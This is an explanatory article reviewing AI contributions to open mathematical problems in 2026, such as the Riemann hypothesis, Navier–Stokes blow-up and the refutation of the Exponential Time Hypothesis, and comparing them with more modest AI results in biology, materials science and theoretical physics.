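A finer grid gives more pairs of dots one inch apart. If an inch equals five grid steps, a dot is one inch from the dots five steps along its row or column, and from those three steps away in one direction and four in the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². That gives it twelve neighbours instead of four. In 1946 Erdős showed that, with carefully chosen spacing, the number of neighbours grows without limit as n increases, though extremely slowly. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, so the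 maximum number of pairs would grow like n raised to a power that approaches 1.

A disproof requires arrangements, for larger and larger n, with more than n to the power 1 + δ pairs, for some fixed δ > 0. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal language model had found them. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that staff asked the model whether Erdős was right, and it produced hundreds of pages of reasoning. The model began with a grid in a higher-dimensional space that had special symmetries, then mapped it down to the plane so that a great many points were the same distance apart. The result is too complicated to draw even for a few points.

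Most mathematicians who reviewed this proof treated it as different in kind from its predecessors. Timothy Gowers of the University of Cambridge wrote that it met the standard of a top journal and that no earlier AI proof had "come close." The reviewers also saw limits to the result, since the tools already existed and a proof that Erdős was right would probably have required deeper ideas. Experts had mostly believed Erdős and tried to prove the conjecture. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard University thought the reviewers would have found a counterexample themselves had they spent the same time looking for one. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto thought the model's advantage was that it could pursue unpromising approaches for longer without getting overwhelmed.

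Daniel Litt, also of Toronto, told Scientific American that the model had been lucky to find a case where experts had missed something. He also guessed that such cases would not be rare, and he was proved right within months.

### A map that folds

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps given by polynomials. In one dimension, the map that sends x to 2x + 1 stretches every part of the line by the same factor and is easy to reverse, while the map that sends x to x² stretches different parts by different amounts and can't be reversed because 1 and −1 both go to 1. In higher dimensions, the Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches volume near each point. The conjecture said that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the first.

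By July 2026 a counterexample from Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The counterexample is a map that has a constant Jacobian determinant but sends two different points to the same place, which anyone can confirm by computing the determinant and substituting the two points. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that this check is extremely quick and that brute force would have been very unlikely to find the example. The objection that a machine merely searched is therefore weaker here than it was against the Pythagorean proof, even though the answer is a single object. A three-dimensional example cannot settle the two-dimensional case.

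### Navier–Stokes, with and without a push

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid's velocity and pressure change over time. Engineers rely on them daily, but nobody knew whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in finite time. This question was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that blow-up can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that several mathematicians coordinated the agents but did not contribute subject expertise. It puts the cost of computing and electricity at $10 million or more, while Aaronson puts the minimum at about $15 million. The proof is 166 pages long and has a version in Lean. It built on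 an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed in the preceding years, and OpenAI and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disagree about how much it owed to others.

The official problem statement allows a solver to choose the force. *7道百萬數學題 AI宣稱攻下2道半* (陳, 2026) reports that critics still thought designing a force specifically to solve the problem exploited a loophole. The complaint makes some physical sense, because a force can keep adding energy to the fluid, whereas an unforced fluid has only its initial energy and loses some of that to friction. But the Clay Mathematics Institute had published the wording 26 years earlier, so people can hardly object to it only after a machine has satisfied it.

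The objection lost most of its importance on November 20, when Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof, made with heavy use of AI, that blow-up can occur with no outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they proved the same for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Tao (2026) notes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* that both proofs have versions a computer can check.

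### The release of October 6

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of results from almost every area of mathematics, whereas the results described above each concerned one problem that somebody had singled out. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the new results to an unreleased internal model. The company had consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton about how to publish them. The group's members include Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten.

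Leech, Fraser and Grietzer went through the release four days later and counted 722 papers on 372 open problems (*On mass-produced math*, 2026). Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports 377 results.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Problems posed to the model | about 4,000 |
| Problems with a published result | 372 |
| Share of the 372 fully solved, according to OpenAI | 63% |
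| Share solved only in special cases | 27% |
| Share with a complete Lean proof | 42% |
| Proofs withdrawn by October 10 | 3 |
| Proofs repaired by October 10 | 14 |
| Results that are counterexamples | 78 (21%) |
| Results published with their prompts | 10 |

Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a success rate of about 9 percent, or about 6 percent if only full solutions count. Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI's earlier announcement gave a rate of 45 percent. A success rate depends on which problems people pose and how much computing each attempt receives, so rates from different sets of problems are not comparable, and the lower figure does not show that the model had become worse. Either rate would be misleading alone. A model that solves one problem in eleven is unreliable for any particular problem, but given 4,000 problems, it still produces more major results than any mathematician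 could in a lifetime.

The price per problem had also fallen steeply. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's subscription service for its strongest public models. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same, all 4,000 attempts would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million, less than the Navier–Stokes proof alone. OpenAI told Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. In such cases, the old objection that people set up the search applies to little more than the choice of problem. However, outsiders cannot examine the process closely because OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

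Nearly four fifths of the October results were not counterexamples, and most were general proofs. This matters because the unit distance result could have suggested that AI was good mainly at disproving things that experts had wrongly believed.

One indication of the problems' importance is that 90 of them appear in ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), a ranking that language models produced by comparing problems in pairs. ProofAtlas describes the ranking as a model-based assessment, not an expert consensus. Leech and colleagues judge at least three of the results to be of Fields Medal standard.

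Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that the release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. In a unique game, a player assigns a value to each variable, and each rule links two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other. The conjecture says that it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which some assignment satisfies nearly every rule from games in which no assignment satisfies more than a tiny share. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

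This has consequences for problems unrelated to games. One such problem is to split the points of a network into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. A fast method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8 percent of the maximum. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard. The release also contained proofs of this and similar limits that do not rely on the conjecture.

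The Unique Games proof has a Lean version, so a computer could confirm it before anyone understood it. Moshkovitz wrote that it used a "completely new bizarre code" with a strange recursive construction, that its citations were often irrelevant, and that she could not read the paper without help from an AI. Her complaint resembles the one about Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem, although people understood the plan of that proof and were only unable to survey its many cases. The plan of the Unique Games proof was itself unfamiliar, but there was evidently an idea to extract from it.

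Some of the improvements are tiny. Multiplying two n-digit numbers had seemed to require about n log n steps, and the release lowers the power of the logarithm from 1 to something like 0.9999999999999. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the results he discussed, and thought people who complained about this misunderstood how mathematics progresses. Other gains are much larger. The longer list on Aaronson's blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, includes a method that multiplies large n-by-n matrices in about n to the power 2.25 steps. The previous best exponent was about 2.37, and applying AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication trick repeatedly gives only 2.79.

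The release also covers the question of how many colours are needed to colour every point of the plane so that no two points exactly one inch apart have the same colour. Seven are enough, and a 2018 proof showed that four are not. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, lists a paper showing that five are not enough either, which leaves six or seven as the minimum.

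Some results in the release are less secure than others. In notes quoted by the *OpenAI Math Collection*, OpenAI warns that some results without Lean proofs "could have issues". Some papers also depend on others. One shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that the same is true for solutions in whole numbers, and Aaronson calls the version for fractions arguably the biggest open problem in the theory of computability. Leech and colleagues note that the 62-page proof relies on two other papers from the release, so it is no more reliable than those papers are.

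### A zero-free strip

The release's leading result concerned the Riemann zeta function. Mathematicians had long known that the zeros still in question lie in a vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis says that they all lie on the strip's centre line. Until October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in an ever-narrower sliver along the strip's edge. OpenAI's model proved in 199 pages that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Because the zeros are symmetric about the centre line, none has a real part below 1/8 either, which leaves a quarter of the strip empty. This means that the number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x to the power 7/8. For x = 10²⁴ that is about 10²¹, whereas the full hypothesis would give about 10¹². Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine that most consequences of the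 Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker result. The proof has a Lean version, in which the theorem takes nine lines to state. The proof introduces a new sieve, a technique for counting primes by filtering out other numbers, but Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called the proof as a whole a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas, some of them Radziwiłł's and his own. OpenAI said that this result did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of computing, so it is poor evidence of what a single prompt with little computing time could do.

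### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

On October 26 OpenAI announced another group of results, including one that most experts had thought false. It concerns 3-SAT, the kind of logic puzzle that Heule and colleagues had translated the Pythagorean colouring problem into. Each condition in the puzzle involves three statements, such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to find out whether all the conditions can be true at once.

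Trying every choice for n statements takes 2^n steps. Better methods had brought the base down from 2 to about 1.31, but each added statement still multiplied the number of steps by a fixed factor. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that this is unavoidable because no method can bring the base below some number greater than 1. Researchers had assumed it in hundreds of papers to show that other problems are hard.

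The exponential time hypothesis is false. For any base above 1, some algorithm solves 3-SAT in fewer steps than that base raised to the number of variables, once that number is large enough. *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* (张, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model found the refutation on October 16 and that OpenAI had a Lean proof the next day. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of its own refutation on the same date, with no human input. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026). Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, two of the computer scientists who first proposed the hypothesis, led a team with Ryan Williams of MIT to examine and explain OpenAI's argument.

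This case weakens the suggestion that AI succeeds only on neglected problems. 3-SAT is among the most studied problems in computer science, and people had been looking for faster ways to solve it for decades. Unlike the answer to the unit distance problem, the answer here is a new algorithm, which others can examine and improve. The result does not settle whether P equals NP, because the algorithm's running time still grows much faster than any fixed power of n.

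The same announcement covered the 1991 local smoothing conjecture, that waves can focus to extreme intensity only briefly. OpenAI's model proved it in every dimension using a new auxiliary equation. The result implies the Kakeya conjecture, that a set containing a line segment of length one in every direction (a Kakeya set) must have the full dimension of the space around it, even if its volume is zero. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl had proved the three-dimensional case of the Kakeya conjecture in 2025.

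### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge announced the proof in a four-page note on his website. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) points out that there was no paper, only the Lean code. The code also proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe how primes divide among sequences such as the numbers ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9.

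The note, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, traces the main idea to an argument by Sergei Stepanov from 1969. Stepanov was working on a simpler version of the hypothesis, in which one counts the solutions of an equation such as y² = x³ + x in a finite number system with p elements. That version says that the number of solutions differs from p by no more than a small multiple of √p. André Weil had proved it in the 1940s, and Stepanov found a more elementary way:

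1. Construct a polynomial that equals zero at every solution.
2. Arrange for each of these zeros to have a high multiplicity m, which means that the polynomial touches zero there so closely that the zero counts m times.
3. Use the fact that a polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counted with multiplicity. There can then be at most D/m solutions.

A higher multiplicity gives a tighter bound. One checks multiplicity by differentiating the polynomial and confirming that the derivatives are also zero. This method is difficult to carry over to the ordinary primes because whole numbers have no derivatives. Alpöge writes that one would need "something like differentiating whole numbers".

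The new proof imitates multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, a standard construction that turns one highly symmetric function into another in a different setting. Each lift in the chain acts as one additional unit of multiplicity. The proof has to control the von Mangoldt sum, which counts primes and their powers up to X, weighting each by a logarithm. Claude proposed a chain of length √X. Alpöge expected this line to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", though he adds that in hindsight the length could hardly have been anything else. Apart from smaller factors, √X is also the size of the error that the hypothesis allows.

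Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two approaches that already worked together in a simplified setting, and that he guided the work to the right analogue of that setting. By his account, Claude then went beyond him, taking dozens of steps as surprising as the chain of length √X. His timeline begins on October 6, when OpenAI announced its model's result on a "Stepanov determinant", and ends less than six weeks later, on November 16, with the proof of the generalized hypothesis that Claude, another company's model, helped to complete.

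The mathematician Michael Rubinstein wrote a guide to the proof for number theorists, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), with the help of three AI systems. Its second version, which has 265 pages, derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, and two lesser estimates. It then reduces the inequality to thirteen further statements and takes what it needs for them from the Lean code instead of proving them outright. Alpöge expected others to simplify the argument greatly, and the code, at least, soon became much shorter. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original 17 million.

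Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that three days after the Riemann announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in the late 1970s. The conjecture concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid, the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two grid with a and b above c and d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger grids, both are sums of a vast number of products and still differ only in some of the signs. The minus signs allow so much cancellation that a computer can find the determinant quickly. Valiant conjectured that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent using only addition and multiplication. Both proofs show that the number of operations needed to compute the permanent of an n-by-n grid must grow faster than any fixed power of n, and Anthropic's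 gives the stronger bound. Experts had long regarded VP ≠ VNP as an easier first step toward proving that P does not equal NP.

### Which Millennium problems remain?

Four of the seven problems still had no complete solution in early December 2026.

| Problem | What it asks | State |
|---|---|---|
| Poincaré conjecture | Is a closed three-dimensional space in which every loop shrinks to a point always a sphere? | Yes; Grigori Perelman proved it in 2002–2003 |
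| Riemann hypothesis | Do the zeta function's remaining zeros all lie on one line? | Yes; proved in November 2026 |
| Navier–Stokes | Can a smooth flow blow up? | Yes; proved with an outside force in September 2026 and without one in November |
| Yang–Mills and the mass gap | Does the theory behind the strong nuclear force exist as exact mathematics, and does it have a mass gap? | Existence proved; mass gap open |
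| P versus NP | Is every problem whose solutions are easy to check also easy to solve? | Open |
| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture | Can a function similar to zeta tell us how many solutions in fractions certain cubic equations have? | Open, with partial results from OpenAI |
| Hodge conjecture | Do certain features of shapes defined by polynomials come from simpler shapes of the same sort? | Open, with partial results from OpenAI |

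The Yang–Mills problem is only half solved. Physicists calculate with the theory successfully, but nobody had shown that it exists as a consistent mathematical object in the four dimensions of space and time. OpenAI's model wrote a proof of existence on September 9, and the company had a formal version by October 16. A committee led by the Nobel laureate David Gross examined it. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the object was Yang–Mills theory, so they devised stronger tests, which the proof passed.

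The other half of the problem is to prove the mass gap, which means showing that the lightest particle the theory can produce has a mass above some fixed positive amount. Antipov (2026), in *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами*, explains that gluons, the particles that carry the strong force, have no rest mass, yet the motion and interaction of quarks and gluons account for nearly all the mass of ordinary matter. The Clay Mathematics Institute awards its prize only for a solution to both halves.

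The Clay Mathematics Institute has not awarded a prize for any of the new results. Its rules require publication in a refereed journal or an equivalent, a wait of at least two years, and broad acceptance among mathematicians, according to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems?* (2026). In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) on December 4, the institute called the Riemann announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance" and defended its unhurried evaluation. The two-year wait for the Riemann hypothesis has not begun because Alpöge released code but no paper.

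## Has AI made comparable discoveries in the empirical sciences?

Several proof-checking programs confirmed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day. A claim about yeast or crystals takes longer to establish because it requires an experiment, which other people usually have to repeat because measurements contain errors. Even a result that repeats reliably may have a different cause from the one its discoverers propose. For example, a drug that makes diseased cells healthier may have acted on a protein other than the intended one, and the effect may not occur outside a dish. Scientists have to judge which explanation fits best, and unlike a valid formal proof, their judgement can be overturned by new evidence decades later.

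### A robot that tested its own hypotheses

In 2009 Ross King and colleagues, then at Aberystwyth University, reported in *Science* on Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about baker's yeast and ran experiments to test them. Biologists knew that yeast carries out certain chemical reactions, but not which genes produce the enzymes responsible. Adam's software looked for candidates by searching for yeast genes that resembled genes for the same enzymes in other organisms. It used a logical model of yeast metabolism to predict which nutrients would affect the growth of yeast lacking a candidate gene. The robot grew such strains with and without those nutrients and compared their growth. It could start more than a thousand experiments a day.

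Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and the team counted 12 as confirmed. For six of the 20, a literature search then turned up strong earlier evidence that was missing from Adam's database. The researchers also checked Adam's conclusions about one enzyme by hand in the laboratory. The discoveries were small, since they filled gaps in a catalogue of genes without changing how biologists understood yeast. But Adam went from hypothesis to experiment and back without human help, which most later and far more capable systems have not done.

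### AlphaFold and the folding problem

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape in the laboratory can take months or years. Since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested how well computer programs can predict shapes from amino-acid sequences. Its organizers hand out the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have found but not published, and later compare the predictions with the measured shapes.

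In November 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100 in CASP, a protein structure prediction contest in which a score of about 90 is considered roughly comparable to experimental results. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, said that "in some sense the problem is solved". The structural biologist Stephen Curry replied with a blog post titled *No, DeepMind has not solved protein folding*.

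They were partly talking about different problems. Biologists had also wanted to know which forces make a chain prefer its final shape, and how it finds that shape so quickly when there are far too many to try in turn. AlphaFold predicts the final shape but doesn't explain how the chain reaches it. It learned from about 170,000 structures already determined by experiment. Its predictions are less useful for the many stretches of protein that have no fixed shape, and Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues later found that even some high-confidence predictions disagreed with experimental data. AlphaFold largely solved structure prediction for single proteins, but it did not solve folding. The Nobel committee used the narrower wording in 2024, when it gave half of the chemistry prize to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind "for protein structure prediction".

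AlphaFold is still the closest match in the natural sciences to the mathematical results. The problem was famous, and the contest's organizers had fixed the test in advance. However, a large team designed the program for this one task, so its success is much weaker evidence of general ability than a proof by a general-purpose language model.

### New materials, or old ones

On November 29, 2023, *Nature* published two papers about AI and new crystals. One described GNoME, a Google DeepMind system in which a neural network estimates the energy of a proposed crystal. A slower physics calculation checked the promising candidates, and its results went back into the network's training data. The system found 2.2 million candidate structures, of which about 380,000 were likely to be stable, meaning they would not tend to break down into other known compounds. Other researchers had independently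 made 736 of them.

In 2024, the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri looked through the stable structures. Many resembled known compounds with one element swapped for a similar one, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements that made them impractical. The chemists had not found any strikingly new compounds, though they expected a list this long to contain some. They also objected to the word "materials", because nobody had shown that the compounds were useful.

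The other paper described the A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Software chose recipes, robots mixed and heated powders, and more software identified the products from the pattern of X-rays they scattered. The paper reported that in 17 days the A-Lab made 41 of 58 target compounds, all of them supposedly new.

Josh Leeman, Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The main problem was that the calculations behind the targets left out disorder. They gave every atom a fixed place, but in a real crystal two similar metals often share their places at random. Leeman and colleagues judged that about two thirds of the reported successes were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, conceded that a person could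 analyse the samples more carefully but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do.

That defence is reasonable for the robots but not for the claim of novelty. The A-Lab's automatic check was its weakest part. Software that reads X-ray patterns has to choose between explanations that fit the data almost equally well, which Lean's kernel never has to do when it checks a proof.

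### Hypotheses from language models

In February 2025 Google announced its AI co-scientist, a group of agents based on the language model Gemini that propose, criticize and rank hypotheses. José Penadés and Tiago Costa at Imperial College London ran the best-known test. Their laboratory studied pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria inside virus-like particles. These pieces make their own shells but not the tails that a particle needs to enter a cell, and a tail usually fits only certain bacteria. Penadés wanted to know why identical pieces nevertheless turned up in many species.

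After years of work, the laboratory had found that the DNA pieces take tails from different viruses and that each kind of tail lets them enter different bacteria, but it had not yet published this. After two days, the AI co-scientist produced a list of hypotheses with this one at the top. Penadés was surprised enough to ask Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not.

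Much of the answer had already been published. In 2023 Penadés's group reported that these DNA pieces take tails from viruses to spread, and the researchers gave the system that paper with the question. The system still had to propose that the tails came from viruses of several species. Penadés told *New Scientist* that all the pieces had been published separately and that the system had put them together. That is useful scientific work, and the unpublished experiments made it an unusually good blind test. But the answer added little to a paper in the prompt, and the people who wrote the prompt knew which question was interesting.

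FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, announced a system called Robin in May 2025. Robin searched the literature on dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and suggested treating it by helping the cells behind the retina clear away debris. It recommended drugs to test, analysed the results, and proposed a further experiment to find which genes the most promising drug affected. In a second round it identified ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribed for glaucoma. People carried out all the laboratory work, and the project took about two and a half months.

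Robin made more of the decisions than the co-scientist had, because it interpreted the data and chose what to do next. Its discovery is also less certain. Ripasudil improved the behaviour of cells in a dish, which is far from showing that it protects people's sight. Earlier research had also linked macular degeneration to the group of enzymes that ripasudil blocks, so the idea was less new than the announcement suggested.

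### Proteins from general-purpose models

Newer models have produced better evidence from the laboratory. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 repeatedly revised a standard procedure for copying DNA, while scientists carried out each version and uploaded the results. The final version yielded 79 times as many correct copies from the same amount of DNA. It relied on two added enzymes, one that untangles the loose ends of the strands and one that guides each end to its match. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (February 2026) reported that an automated laboratory run with Ginkgo Bioworks had cut the cost of producing protein by 40 percent.

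On November 24, 2026, OpenAI announced proteins that GPT-6 models had designed using reasoning and ordinary code (*GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*). One aim was to make small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do. 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6's success rate in laboratory tests was still lower than that of specialized models.

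| Designs | Tested | Bound their target | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New small proteins for five targets | 322 | 35 | 10.9% |
| New binding loops for six nanobodies (small antibodies) | 182 | 128 | 70% |
| Redesigned pieces of five therapeutic antibodies | 272 | 179 | 66% |

The lower rows have higher success rates because the models were altering molecules that already bound. For the new small proteins, GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes, and specialized models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. All five targets had at least one success. 凤凰网 points out that the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design program from 2023, reported a 19 percent success rate. The two figures come from different experiments, so they aren't directly comparable, but GPT-6.2 had clearly not made specialized programs obsolete.

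Anthropic instead let its models use specialized programs as tools. People wrote down general working knowledge about designing binders but made no design decisions for any target. Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview then worked for 24 to 48 hours on each campaign, and two outside laboratories made the delivered designs without changes and measured the resulting proteins. Of the 16 targets, 15 gave usable measurements, and Claude found binders for 14 of those. This result counts targets with at least one successful design, while OpenAI's 11 percent counts individual designs, so the two figures are not comparable.

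These are impressive engineering results that can be tested quickly and fairly clearly. They resemble AlphaEvolve's record-breaking constructions more than the proof of a conjecture, because a protein that sticks to its target doesn't by itself explain anything biologists had failed to understand.

### Fifty calculations in theoretical physics

Theoretical physicists can do much of their work without a laboratory, so their field is a good one for studying the reason for the gap. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 research calculations whose answers had not been published. A leading specialist could do a typical one in about a day. One task is to adapt a calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four, which requires finding the original paper, changing its equations and solving them numerically without being misled where they break down.

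GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web access, got 49 of the 50 right at an average cost of under $3. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 got 46. Without web access, both scored 46, which suggests that the models had memorized much of the literature. The one problem Astra missed was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and its wording was slightly misleading.

Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that Astra's score was lower at first, when it seemed to have solved nearly 90 percent of the problems. The researchers showed it the official solutions and asked where it had gone wrong. Astra replied that the mistakes were in the solutions, and the specialists who wrote them agreed. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, who wrote one of the faulty solutions, now sends Astra one of his old papers every day to check for errors.

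Chandra and colleagues told contributors to publish any important results instead of donating them, so the collection consists of "turn-the-crank" problems, which extend a known result by known techniques. The test left out two earlier parts of research, choosing a theory and finding a good question. The researchers write that autonomous agents had not yet achieved a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

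Models' reasoning looked weaker in another test, *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which altered the assumptions of published theories and asked models to derive the consequences. Five models solved between 19 and 74 percent of these problems without tools. Tools helped four of them, but conceptual errors and missing arguments remained.

### The Standard Model on a grid

In October 2026 a physicist and an AI together produced a result that comes closer to a fundamental advance. The Standard Model describes the known elementary particles and every force except gravity. Physicists usually calculate with it by treating the interactions as small corrections, but this method fails for quantities such as the mass of the proton. The alternative is to replace continuous space and time with a grid, or lattice, of points.

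The weak force makes this difficult because it treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently. The most natural way to put a left-handed particle on the grid also produces an unwanted right-handed partner. Newsroom America's *Physicist Proposes Candidate Lattice Definition of the Standard Model* (2026) explains that a method called overlap fermions can remove the partner but leaves one quantity, a phase, unspecified. Physicists had to find a rule for the phase that respected the symmetries of the theory. Martin Lüscher had found one for a simpler class of theories, but the problem had remained unsolved for the full Standard Model for more than 25 years.

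Nathaniel Craig of the University of California, Santa Barbara, a visiting scientist at OpenAI, had a strategy but could not prove that it worked in every necessary case. GPT-6 Astra took the lead on the detailed proof. *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions* (Craig, 2026) compares the description of left-handed particles on successively finer grids and constructs the missing rule from the differences. Craig calls the result a "candidate" definition of the Standard Model.

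Specialists have received it well. *A Note On Lattice Definition of Gauge Theories With Chiral Fermions* (2026) credits Craig with having "overcome the difficulties" with several new ideas, and mentions that another physicist, Hsu, soon published a further construction. Doubts remain about what the definition can do. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) quotes Craig as calling it "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice". Nobody has yet shown that the theory behaves properly as the grid becomes infinitely fine.

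Craig's result is important physics, but its central claim is a theorem about a theory that experiments had supported for decades. Like OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory exists, it adds nothing to what physicists know about which particles or forces there are. Fredkin's old requirement was that a program find some of the pivotal ideas. Craig supplied the strategy, so the result would meet that requirement only if the ideas in the detailed proof count as pivotal.

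### A disputed theory of quantum gravity

Physicists have no accepted quantum theory of gravity. When they treat gravity like the other forces, their calculations produce infinities they cannot remove consistently. On November 25, 2026, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a Stanford physicist who also works on OpenAI's reasoning team, released an 83-page proposal for a quantum gravity framework. *AI辅助提出量子引力新框架引争议* (张, 2026) reports that he worked on it with GPT-6 Astra for months and used about 400 million tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes. The proposal's acknowledgements don't list which calculations and proofs the AI contributed.

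*An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) begins with a causal diamond, the region of spacetime that a signal can pass through on its way from one event to a later one. Its boundary consists of two cones of light rays that meet in a sphere. Einstein's equations are simpler on these cones, so Chandrasekaran solves part of them there and applies quantum theory to what is left. He measures the diamond's size with a "clock" that tracks how long the rays take to reach the sphere. Gravitational waves delay the rays, so a limit on the clock restricts both the sphere's area and the radiation inside. Chandrasekaran argues that such a limit leaves only finitely many independent quantum states. From this he recovers the accepted formula, in which a black hole's entropy is proportional to the area of its horizon.

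Four days later, Mogni (2026) argued in *Comment on "An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone"* that two steps do not work as written. The first assumes that some states exist below the limit. The uncertainty principle prevents all the fluctuations along a light ray from being small at once, and the unavoidable minimum grows as one examines shorter stretches of the ray. In a simplified version of the theory, Mogni proves that the lowest possible clock reading eventually exceeds any limit, so no states are left. Whether the full theory escapes this problem is still open. The other step joins two regions to show that the number of states is finite, but it uses a sum that is finite only if the number of states is already finite.

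Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London found the same circularity. In *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026), he calls Chandrasekaran a serious physicist but says the paper does not come close to establishing a quantum theory of gravity. He had a group of Claude agents list the known obstacles to this kind of approach and check the paper against them. They judged that, of 21 obstacles, the paper solved one minor one, avoided seven, assumed away six and did not mention the other seven. Oppenheim did not check every detail of the agents' work, and he is developing a competing theory, so the tally is weaker evidence than the specific faults that he and Mogni identified.

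According to 张, the mathematician Peter Woit saw no substantial progress in the paper, and the astrophysicist Hontas Farmer noted that it overlapped with earlier work and made no new testable prediction. The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri thought the paper had made some progress but doubted that it would have attracted so much attention before the rise of AI.

### Why is the record thinner than in mathematics?

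AI has not yet made a discovery in the empirical sciences that matches what it did in mathematics in 2026. AlphaFold solved a problem of comparable importance, but it was built specifically for that problem. General-purpose models have designed useful proteins, proposed sensible hypotheses, and calculated as well as leading physicists, but none has found a new law or mechanism that specialists call fundamental.

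This is partly because experiments take time. Both OpenAI and Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) give this as the reason biology has moved more slowly than mathematics and physics. GPT-6 Astra appeared only in September 2026, so it could not yet have produced a discovery that needs a year of laboratory work. For slow sciences such as medicine, the lack of a great result by December is very weak evidence that the models couldn't produce one.

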